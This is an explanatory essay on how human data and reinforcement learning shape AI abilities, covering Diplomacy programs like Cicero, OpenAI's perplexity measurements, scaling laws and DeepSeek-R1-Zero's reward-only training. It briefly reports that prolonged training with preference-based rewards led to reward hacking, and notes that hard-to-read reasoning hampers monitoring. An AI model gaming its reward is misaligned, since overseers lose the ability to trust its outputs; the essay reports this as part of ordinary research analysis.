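Suppose people give a certain order 90 per cent of the time, for an expected score of 0.20, and a rarer one 10 per cent of the time, for an expected score of 0.30. The program's choice then depends on λ:

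| λ | Usual order | Rarer, better order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 77% | 23% |
| 0.01 | 0.04% | 99.96% |

With a small λ, the program departs from human habits when it has something to gain. If the two orders had equal expected scores, it would choose them 90 and 10 per cent of the time whatever the value of λ. The penalty therefore favors the human convention among those that work equally well, a choice that self-play alone leaves to chance. The copies that play the other six countries in training are under the same penalty, so the program also learns how good a position is when its neighbours behave roughly like people.

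The researchers improved on a single λ by drawing it at random from a range, to represent players who follow common practice to different degrees. During a game, their program, Diplodocus, assumed this range when predicting the other players' orders and used a very low λ to choose its own.

Starting from human play was not enough without a penalty for departing from it. In games among a mixed population of programs, DORA scored 13 per cent, a similar program started from human play scored 15 per cent, and the two versions of Diplodocus, which had the penalty, scored 28 and 29 per cent. The unpenalised programs also became worse at predicting human moves as training went on. In AlphaStar's tests, RL from a human start had likewise done much better when the program was continually penalised for departing from human play.

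Bakhtin and colleagues then ran a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that one player was a program but not which one. Among the 43 participants with at least five games, the two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third by Elo rating, with average scores of 27 and 26 per cent. DORA ranked 32nd with 13 per cent, close to an equal share among seven players. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which program was which, and all picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with. The standard error on each Diplodocus score was 4 points, so the tournament shows expert-level play but, as the researchers acknowledge, does not show that Diplodocus was better than the best people.

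### Cicero: adding conversation

The full game includes negotiation, which makes the problem of conventions much worse, because a language is an enormous set of conventions. Programs that learn to communicate only with each other tend to invent codes that work well but that people can't read. Late in 2022, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, presented Cicero, which combined a planner similar to Diplodocus with a language model.

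The language model had 2.7 billion parameters, or adjustable weights, and had learned from internet text and then from nearly 13 million messages that people sent in 40,408 online games of Diplomacy. On its own, such a model can only imitate how players talk. To make its messages match a plan, the team labelled each training message with the moves it implied for the sender and recipient, and trained the model to write messages that fitted given moves.

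During a game, Cicero used the board and the conversation so far to predict what each player would do. Its planner chose a move for Cicero and a desired move for the player it was talking to, and the language model wrote a message based on both moves, such as a request for support into Bulgaria. Filters discarded messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or revealed too much. After each reply, Cicero updated its predictions and planned again. The planner also considered whether a player would gain by breaking a promise, rather than assuming the promise would be kept.

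Experts who rated sample messages judged 21 per cent to be of notably high quality when the model had only the conversation as input, 29 per cent when it also had the state of the game, and 37 per cent when it had the planned moves as well. Its perplexity on human messages, a measure of how well it predicted them in which lower is better, fell only slightly, from 8.02 to 7.70.

Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league and had an average score of 25.8 per cent, against 12.4 per cent for its 82 human opponents. It ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than one game. The players did not know they were facing a program until the study was over. Diplodocus had a similar average score, but against different people and in games without messages, so comparing the two doesn't show how much conversation added to Cicero's score. The language model clearly made it possible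 for Cicero to take part in games with messages, where it sent and received an average of 292 per game.

General-purpose language models already have this ability. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) gave a range of models a written description of the board and found that they could play the full game without special training. The larger models played best.

### How much depends on dealing with people

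Diplomacy is stronger evidence than StarCraft that self-play can need human data. Human records shortened the search in StarCraft, but a hand-made reward or much more computation might have done the same. In Diplomacy, even unlimited computation would not have revealed which conventions people use. Nor should it reveal the conventions people use in negotiating, teaching, managing a team and most other work that involves being understood.

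There is some evidence that self-play can produce agents that cooperate with people without human data. OpenAI found that OpenAI Five could play alongside human teammates, although it had trained only with copies of itself. The developers had expected this to need separate training. But Dota teammates share one goal and can see what the others are doing, so they have less to agree on in advance than allies in Diplomacy do. OpenAI also reported testers' impressions rather than a measured win rate. Other researchers have designed self-play methods that avoid arbitrary conventions without using human data, but Bakhtin and colleagues noted in 2022 that these had worked only in simplified settings.

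A system could also learn human conventions by interacting with people instead of studying records. Silver and Sutton would count that as experience. But learning this way requires a lot of practice, and people can't provide 45,000 years of it, while websites already held well over 100,000 human games of Diplomacy.

Staying close to human play might also limit how good a system can become. RL did take AlphaStar beyond the level of the players it imitated, from above 84 per cent of players to above 99.8 per cent. But neither AlphaStar nor the Diplomacy programs clearly surpassed the best humans, whereas AlphaGo Zero and the two-player version of DORA did, without using human games. These games differ too much for the comparison to show whether staying close to human play was the reason.

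Much of what people hope a superintelligence will do would not involve conventions in this way. A strange style doesn't make a proof invalid, and a battery stores the same charge whether or not its designer thinks like a chemist. For such problems, human data may save a lot of searching, as it did in StarCraft, but the Diplomacy results give no reason to think it is necessary. The system would still need human data to find out what people want or to persuade them to build what it designs.

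## Predicting human text: OpenAI's base models, 2022 to 2026

In Diplomacy, AI systems learned conventions from human data that they could not find through self-play. Language models learn far more from human data. By predicting text, they learn languages, facts, some arithmetic and many examples of reasoning before any reinforcement learning begins. If later techniques mostly harness what pretraining has created, as Pachocki holds, the best guide to progress is how well a base model predicts text it has not seen. In November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's measurements of this, starting with GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT.

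### Why prediction takes more than grammar

A model can greatly lower its loss by learning spelling, grammar and common phrases, but further gains have to come from other abilities, such as arithmetic. Suppose an invoice lists 17 chairs at £43 each, and the total comes next. A model that has learned only that a three-digit number belongs there gives the correct total, 731, a probability of about one in 900, for a loss of 6.8, while a model that can multiply gives it a probability near 1, for a loss near zero. Memorising totals won't help much because there are too many possible invoices, so training favours weights that carry out the multiplication. Similarly, a model that has learned how chemicals behave can better predict a chemist's notes.

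In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues tested this idea on the board game Othello. They trained a network to predict the next move in 20 million randomly generated games, each written as a list of squares. The network never saw a board or the rules, yet its preferred move was legal 99.99 per cent of the time. The researchers could also work out from the network's internal activity which squares were empty and which player held each of the others. When they altered that activity to represent a different board, the network's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on that board. The network had therefore built a model of the game and used it to make predictions. The experiment shows that learning to predict can produce this kind of understanding, but Othello is a small game with exact rules, so the result doesn't establish how often this happens with ordinary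 text.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI has tracked log-perplexity privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The company tests GPT-3.5 and later models on code from its internal codebase, which it keeps out of training. KIberblick's German summary of Pachocki's essay, *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), lists the main levels and the abilities he links to them. The third column here converts each loss into a typical probability for the true token.

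| Model | Log-perplexity | Probability of true token | Abilities linked to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful written reasoning, the starting point for later reasoning models |
| Current models | below 0.8 | over 45% | Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
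| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | Further transformative abilities, not specified |

The probability is a geometric mean over all the tokens, equal to *e* raised to minus the loss. A fall in loss from 0.91, for GPT-4, to 0.76, for a model that solves open problems in mathematics, raises the probability from 40 to 47 per cent, a factor of *e*^0.15, or 1.16. The gains multiply along a text, so this seemingly small difference per token makes a passage of 100 tokens about 3.3 million times as probable.

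The gains are also probably uneven across tokens. Code is full of tokens that any decent model predicts almost perfectly, such as closing brackets. If nine tokens in ten had not improved, the tenth would account for the whole fall, and its probability would have risen 4.5-fold, for example from 2 to 9 per cent. The tokens with the most room for improvement are probably those that depend on what the program is meant to do.

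Pachocki prefers log-perplexity to benchmarks because models soon reach top scores on a benchmark, while OpenAI has used log-perplexity for years and found it a reliable sign of new abilities. According to KIberblick, he recalls that after OpenAI moved to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, solutions to long-open problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread.

However, OpenAI matched abilities to levels only after the abilities had appeared. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level. Pachocki doesn't know what abilities the next window will bring either, and thinks it's possible that nobody is testing for them today. A falling loss may therefore indicate that new abilities are close, but not which ones.

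### A flat stretch and a steep fall

OpenAI's base models improved unevenly. Mowshowitz points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training (all the training after pretraining) and from the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model. The loss started falling again with GPT-5.3 and was much lower by GPT-6.2.

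*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), from the evaluator METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models, leaving the company's internal model out of the fit. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's Swedish report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range for this multiple as four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. The steeper line is also based on only about nine months of models.

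One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, a series of a pseudonymous user's posts on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of ordinary research and a surplus of computing power all at once. As evidence, gw cites OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition together. On this account, progress should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. If AI systems are instead speeding up the research, the steep fall could continue.

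Anthropic's figures somewhat support the catching-up explanation. In December, its chief science officer published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thought the difference might be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat. Anthropic would then have had less catching up to do. The two companies use different test data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

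Measurement problems may also have exaggerated the break. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. He also says OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, which it introduced with GPT-4o. The loss is an average per token, so it depends on token length. If a new tokenizer covers the same code with a tenth fewer tokens, a model that predicts the code equally well has a loss of 1.01 instead of 0.91. An error in this direction would hide progress between 2023 and 2025 and make the later fall look more sudden. It would not explain the 2026 fall itself unless the tokenizer changed again.

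Another concern is that recent models may have trained on more code, which would lower their loss on code more than on other text. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built *Paloma*, a benchmark covering 546 domains of English and code, because a single test set mixes different kinds of language. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured 19 models with downloadable weights on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, and found that the three sets of scores rose and fell closely together. Using code as the test text therefore seems less of a problem, though Ivanov could not test OpenAI's private models.

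OpenAI could settle much of the argument by publishing the model size, training data and computing power behind each point on the chart. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) asks for the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis. Without that information, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from spending more and how much came from better methods.

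### Ability that the loss does not measure

Much of the progress in AI since 2024 doesn't appear in the loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its first reasoning model, o1, have the same loss, about 0.904, but The Rupture Brief reports that they score 127 and 142.5 on the capability index that Kaplan used. The research group Epoch AI, whose index combines many benchmarks into one scale, finds a similar gap. It also calculates that after reasoning models arrived in September 2024, the best score rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. The loss doesn't reflect these gains because it measures the base model's immediate guess at each token, before RL and without any written reasoning.

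Pachocki acknowledges this but can still argue that RL used what pretraining had built, since by his account written reasoning only became useful at GPT-4's level. But two models with equal losses had very different abilities, so prediction alone didn't produce the result.

Ivanov estimated how much progress happens without better prediction. Log-perplexity and release date together accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in capability scores among the 19 open models. With log-perplexity held constant, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. About half of the progress (95 per cent interval 35 to 75 per cent) therefore came without a fall in log-perplexity. This is a correlation among open models, and Ivanov is unsure whether it holds for the leading private ones.

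The steep fall in the loss of OpenAI's models hasn't produced an obvious jump in ability. According to Techkoll, METR researchers found no break in early 2026 in Epoch AI's index or in a similar one of their own. They hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to reason for longer, and that this skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes. If they are right, OpenAI's models improved mainly in their use of tokens before 2026 and more in their loss afterwards, so their overall ability rose more smoothly than either.

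A model can have a lower loss than another and still answer fewer questions correctly. Suppose a quiz has two options per question. One model gives the right option a probability of 0.9 on nine questions out of ten and 0.001 on the tenth, so it chooses correctly 90 per cent of the time, with an average loss of 0.79. A second model gives the right option a probability of 0.49 on every question, so it never chooses correctly, but its average loss is lower, at 0.71. Real models rarely behave like this, and loss has followed ability well across large differences. A small difference in loss, however, may not reflect a difference in ability.

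### Model size, data and the supply of human text

Researchers can forecast the loss fairly well from the size of a model and the amount of text it trains on. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and fitted this scaling law:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is a floor, representing the part of the text that no model could predict. The other two terms are penalties for having a limited model and limited data. The computation needed for training grows roughly with N × D, so each row of this table requires about a hundred times as much as the row above:

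| Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |

The first hundredfold increase lowers the loss by 0.12 and the second by 0.06. These values are not comparable with OpenAI's, which come from different text. A 2024 replication by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues also found different constants, including a higher floor. But the returns still diminish, so a sudden acceleration like OpenAI's is surprising and would take either a very large jump in computing power or better methods and data.

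The first row describes Chinchilla, a model that DeepMind built to test the law. It outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size, after training with about the same computation but more than four times as much text. Developers concluded that they had been making models too large for their data, and their demand for text grew quickly.

In the first version of *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2022), Villalobos and colleagues forecast that developers would probably exhaust high-quality text before 2026. In their 2024 revision, they estimated the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. By then they had learned that carefully filtered web pages could be as useful as edited sources, and that models could benefit from training on the same text several times. In *Scaling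 Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues had found that up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as new text.

Developers can also extend the supply of training data with synthetic data, text written by models. The Kimi K2 report (2025), by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, compares repeating passages with rewording them. A model that trained ten times on the same passages answered 23.8 per cent of a set of factual questions correctly, while one that trained once on each of ten reworded versions answered 28.9 per cent. Rewording helps a model learn more from the same facts but doesn't add new ones. Synthetic data can go beyond its human sources when developers check it, for example by keeping only the programs that pass their tests.

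Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that when each generation of models learns from the output of the last, rare content disappears and quality collapses. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that this did not happen if developers kept the original human data and added the synthetic text to it. The shortage of human text is therefore less of a barrier than it seemed in 2022, but models trained this way no longer learn only from human text. OpenAI hasn't disclosed what its recent base models trained on, so the steep fall of 2026 is good evidence for prediction as a training method but weaker evidence for human text as the training data.

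### Does imitating people set a ceiling?

A model trained to predict human text has to predict every author in its data, so it uses the context to infer which kind of author it is dealing with. To continue a passage that reads like the work of a careful physicist, it needs the physicist's knowledge, and to continue a beginner's passage, it needs the beginner's misconceptions. A common objection to this route is that a model trained to imitate people can at best equal them. That objection is mistaken if it means that the model will write like an average author.

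A model can also outperform everyone it learned from, because people make different mistakes. Suppose 40 per cent of weak chess players find the best move in some position, and the others divide evenly among six bad moves. A perfect imitator gives the best move a probability of 0.4 and each bad one 0.1. It plays as badly as the people it copies if it picks moves at random according to those probabilities, but it finds the best move every time if it always picks the most probable one. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Transcendence*, training a network only on games by players rated up to 1,000. When the network favored its most probable moves, it played at about 1,500. The method can't correct a mistake that most players share, and a network trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them.

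A more basic reason why the loss doesn't limit a model to human ability is that much text records things its author didn't work out by thinking. A chemist may write down an instrument reading in a laboratory notebook after having had no idea what it would be. To predict that reading, a model would have to understand the reaction better than the chemist did. Yudkowsky made this argument in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), noting that predicting everything people write is harder than being one of those people. The argument shows that a perfect predictor would be far beyond human ability, but not that training on a finite amount of text will produce anything close to one.

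The most advanced skills make up so little of the training data that they hardly affect the average loss. If one token in 100,000 comes from research-level mathematics, doubling the probability of every such token lowers the loss by only 0.000007, so a model of limited size can lower its loss more by learning almost anything else. Nobody knows how far current models' loss is above the floor. KIberblick reports Pachocki's caveat that, close to the floor, a tiny improvement in loss could correspond to a large jump in ability.

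Some knowledge isn't in the text in any form. A model may combine facts that no single person had put together, but if the existing evidence fits two theories equally well, only a new experiment can decide between them. Even when a base model could give a better answer, its training favors the one people would probably have given. The network that DeepMind trained on human Go games had both problems, and although it predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, it played worse.

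Human text also leaves out most of the work behind it. A mathematician may spend months on failed attempts, throw them away, and publish a one-page proof. A base model trained on that page learns from the finished argument but from little of the search that led to it, and it has to predict each token with a fixed amount of computation. Reasoning models can do some of that search in writing, and RL can train them to do it without human examples of the missing steps.

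## Reasoning learned by reward alone: DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a base model could learn through RL alone to write out its search for a solution, with no worked examples added after pretraining. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature* that September, described the model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The result intensified the dispute over whether reward creates abilities or only brings out existing ones.

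R1-Zero was made by applying RL to a model that had already learned from human data. That model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters and had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. In a supplement to the paper, the team acknowledges that this text included a great deal of mathematics and code, and therefore many examples of reasoning. Some of the web pages also contained answers from OpenAI's models. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which its name recalls, R1-Zero did not start from random weights, and its training was not self-play because it had no opponent.

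### How GRPO works

DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), first appeared in the company's *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Each training step of R1-Zero had four parts:

1. **Sample.** The model writes 16 answers to each of 32 questions, with its reasoning first and its final answer after it.
2. **Score.** A program rewards an answer if the final result is right, which it decides by comparing it with a known solution or by running software tests. It gives a second reward for the correct layout. It does not judge the reasoning.
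3. **Compare.** The program works out how far each answer's reward *r* lies above or below the average for its group of 16. This is the answer's advantage: A = (r − group average) / group standard deviation.
4. **Update.** Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable.

Suppose four of the 16 answers to a question are right and all 16 have the correct layout, so the layout reward cancels out. With 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The size of the push depends on how many answers succeed:

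| Right answers out of 16 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

A rare success gets a strong push, while a question that the model always gets wrong teaches it nothing.

Two restraints keep the updates small. Clipping removes the incentive to change an answer's probability by more than a set factor in one update. There is also a penalty for departing from a reference model, measured by the same divergence used to keep Diplodocus close to human play. Diplodocus's reference was a fixed model of human players, but DeepSeek replaced R1-Zero's reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps and gave the penalty a very small weight. R1-Zero could therefore move far from the base model over its 10,400 steps.

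The older standard algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer. That network is usually about as large as the model itself, and the prediction is hard because the model may later revise what it has written. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, so it doesn't need a second network. But every token in an answer then shares the same advantage, so when a right answer contains a pointless detour, training reinforces the detour too.

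### What R1-Zero learned

The model wrote about 5.3 million answers during the run, slightly more than the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in its first three days. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised this to 86.7 per cent. Both of these later figures are far above the average score of human competitors.

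The model's written reasoning grew steadily longer, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although nothing in the reward favored length. When the team doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, accuracy and length both jumped. The model also increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, and at one point it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often. This probably happened because answers with more checking were right more often, so GRPO reinforced the checking along with the correct answers.

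R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. Guo and colleagues suspect the mixing happened because the base model had learned mostly from text in those two languages. A reward for the final result doesn't train a model to keep to one language or to write for a human reader. If people are to monitor the reasoning, its readability matters for safety as well as convenience.

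### The examples added to make R1

DeepSeek built a second model, R1, to fix these problems and to handle tasks such as writing, where no program can check the answer. The team first trained the base model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a readable, conversational style. It then ran RL with an added reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance. A second round of supervised training combined successful answers from the RL model with examples of writing and question answering. The final stage was more RL, with additional rewards from models that judged helpfulness and safety. The team used the preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training with them led to reward hacking.

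Guo and colleagues tested the model after each stage:

| Test | R1-Zero | First examples | First RL | More examples | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

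As in Diplomacy, human data mattered most for dealing with people. The added data made R1 much better at following instructions and giving answers people would prefer, but it hardly changed the model's final score in mathematics and lowered its score in science. When the model had been trained on only the first examples, it scored well below R1-Zero on AIME, which the team attributes to the small number of examples.

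### Letting the base model try again and again

R1-Zero's AIME score rose fivefold, but that does not show that it could solve kinds of problem that had been beyond the base model. If the base model finds a right answer once in 50 attempts and RL raises this to 40 in 50, the score improves enormously on a problem the base model could already solve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, therefore compared models using pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. Researchers estimate it by collecting *n* answers to a problem, of which *c* are right:

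pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*, so the fraction is the share of choices that contain only wrong answers. With two right answers out of ten, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53 per cent.

The ranking of two models can reverse as *k* grows. Imagine a test with two problems. The base model solves the first in 10 per cent of attempts and the second in 2 per cent. After RL, the model solves the first in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves the second. The average scores are then:

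| Attempts allowed | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 10 | 42% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In one experiment, they trained a model with 7 billion parameters on competition problems and tested it on different ones. Its score with one attempt rose from 10.2 to 28.3 per cent over 450 steps, while its score with 256 attempts fell from 69.1 to 63.9 per cent. On AIME 2024, another RL model solved 19 of the 30 problems when allowed many attempts. Its base model solved 23, including all 19 that the RL model solved.

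Lucky guesses could explain some of the base model's successes. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64 per cent chance of getting any given problem right at least once. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems. The base model had produced at least one valid argument for five of the six solved AIME problems they could judge. In another of its correct answers, it calculated a negative number of residents in a town, flagged the error and started again, so it already had some of the self-correction that seemed to emerge in R1-Zero. The reversal also appeared in programming, where passing a full set of tests by luck is nearly impossible.

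Yue and colleagues concluded that RL made models more efficient at finding solutions the base model could already reach, but narrowed the range of solutions they could find. This fits Pachocki's view that later training mostly harnesses what pretraining built. By contrast, Yue and colleagues found that a distilled model, which learns from a stronger model's answers, outperformed its base model however many attempts the models were given. They suggested that AlphaGo Zero could keep discovering strategies because Go has far fewer possible actions than language. A language model can explore only text close to what it already tends to write, because almost everything else is nonsense that earns no reward.

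The experiments used open models of up to 32 billion parameters and did not include R1-Zero. The measure also overstates what a base model can do in practice, because someone has to pick the right answer out of 256. A proof checker makes this easy, but for an open question with no verifier, picking the right answer may be as hard as solving the problem.

### Do the curves really cross?

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) tested whether the reversals could be statistical noise. Of nine public RL models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, only one met the standard for a real reversal. It met the standard narrowly, and failed after a correction for testing several models. The other reversals could still be real, because tests with 1,000 problems often miss a small loss. Yang calculated that one comparison would need 8,000 problems to detect the loss reliably.

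The limit on answer length mattered a great deal. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out of space in 31 per cent of its answers and its RL version in 12 per cent, and unfinished answers count as wrong. The two models' curves did not cross at this limit but clearly crossed at 32,000 tokens.

Yang then used the longer limit to test four RL models on 1,060 competition problems chosen to avoid overlap with training data. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model once the number of attempts reached somewhere between about 11 and 63. The other two, with 7 billion parameters, showed no reliable loss.

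One of the smaller models came from *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), an early reply to Yue and colleagues. *ProRL* argues that RL can make new problems solvable if it continues for long enough, and its evidence includes puzzles on which the base model did poorly. In Yang's test, the *ProRL* model gained 11.4 points with one attempt but lost 2.1 with 128. This loss is compatible with the puzzle results, because a model can learn to solve unfamiliar puzzles and still stop finding some solutions in competition mathematics.

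The losses were also more selective than the word "narrowing" implies. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model solved one of them in 105 attempts and the other in none. Across the models Yang studied, most hard problems became easier, but on 2 to 3 per cent of the problems that the base model could solve, the RL model gave the same wrong answer almost every time. GRPO can cause this when a wrong line of reasoning resembles one that works on other problems, because it reinforces habits as well as individual solutions.

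### A few decisions in each answer

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined which tokens in a model's answers account for the improvement. Their base model scored 10.0 per cent on 120 AIME problems, and its RL version scored 19.3 per cent. As the base model wrote its answers, they substituted the RL model's top-ranked token wherever it differed from the base model's. This changed only 4 per cent of tokens but raised the score to 18.4 per cent, which is about 90 per cent of the gain. Making the base model begin every answer with "Alright", as the RL model did, recovered 35 per cent of the gain by itself.

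If RL only made the base model more decisive, favoring the answers that the base model already considers most probable should give the same result. The researchers tried an approximate version of this, and it brought no consistent gain on AIME. The RL model was therefore making choices that the base model would not have favored. But the base model could carry out nearly everything that followed from those choices, so RL seems to have taught it which line of reasoning to pursue more than how to do the mathematics. The experiment covers one kind of problem and cannot show whether the few choices borrowed from the RL model count as a new ability.

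### Problems the starting model never solves

A stricter test uses tasks that the starting model cannot do at all. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) created a programming language that no model had seen, based on a puzzle game about sorting robots. Their starting model, which had already had some training after pretraining, solved none of 100 test puzzles with 128 attempts at each. With no success in 12,800 attempts, its average success rate was very probably below 0.03 per cent.

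Ordinary GRPO made no progress because every answer in a group earned zero. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed, and after about 100 steps switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The model solved fewer than 1 per cent of the puzzles for another 450 steps, but then its success rate rose sharply until it solved all of the test puzzles.

This is strong evidence that RL can do more than make existing solutions more frequent. However, as with OpenAI Five's rewards for collecting gold, people had to give the model a way to progress from failure to success. In related tests, trained models could handle harder versions of a task and combinations of skills, but mostly failed when a problem needed an unconventional approach.

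One doubt remains, because nobody knows everything a commercial model saw in pretraining. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, removed it by pretraining a small model on an artificial language of rewriting rules. One rule might replace "ae" with "c", and another "bc" with "a". The task was to reduce a long string to a single symbol within 256 tokens, and the harder problems were too long to solve one rule at a time. On the two hardest groups, the pretrained model failed in all 1,024 attempts at every problem. After RL with a reward only for the final symbol, it solved problems in both groups within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge steps, for instance by replacing "bae" directly with "a", although the pretraining data contained no merged steps.

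RL developed these shortcuts only if the model had seen the simple steps in long enough sequences during pretraining. Seeing the same number of steps in isolation was not enough. The researchers conclude that RL builds procedures from what the model learned in pretraining. They found a similar effect in a 4-billion-parameter language model that learned to simplify logic circuits. The length limit narrows the result somewhat, because with more space the original models might have solved some of these problems the slow way.

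Even if RL only makes each step more reliable, it can greatly increase how often a model solves problems that combine many steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL creates new abilities this way. Suppose a problem needs 30 steps in a row, and the base model gets each one right 70 per cent of the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 44,000 attempts. If RL raises the reliability of each step to 95 per cent, the model succeeds in 21 per cent of attempts. Without learning any new step, the model can now solve a problem that it could not have solved in any realistic number of attempts.

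### When RL adds something

The difficulty of the training problems explains much of the disagreement. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained small models on arithmetic problems with two to ten operations. RL improved the models' first attempts at such problems but not their scores with 128 attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found for mathematics. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could occasionally solve, raised scores with 128 attempts by as much as 42 per cent on problems beyond the pretraining range. Training on problems that were much too hard did not bring this benefit. RL also did not help the models transfer a skill to a new setting, such as from problems about zoos to problems about schools, unless at least about 1 per cent of the pretraining data came from that setting.

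These models had 100 million parameters and solved artificial problems, so the thresholds may not apply to large models. The general pattern fits other work, though. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that for factual questions, where a model either met the fact in pretraining or did not, RL mainly makes it easier for the model to recall what it already knows. In tasks where a model acts over several turns and sees the results, *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) finds that RL models stay ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grows. Yue and colleagues had suggested that this kind of interaction might allow RL to give a model abilities its base model lacks.

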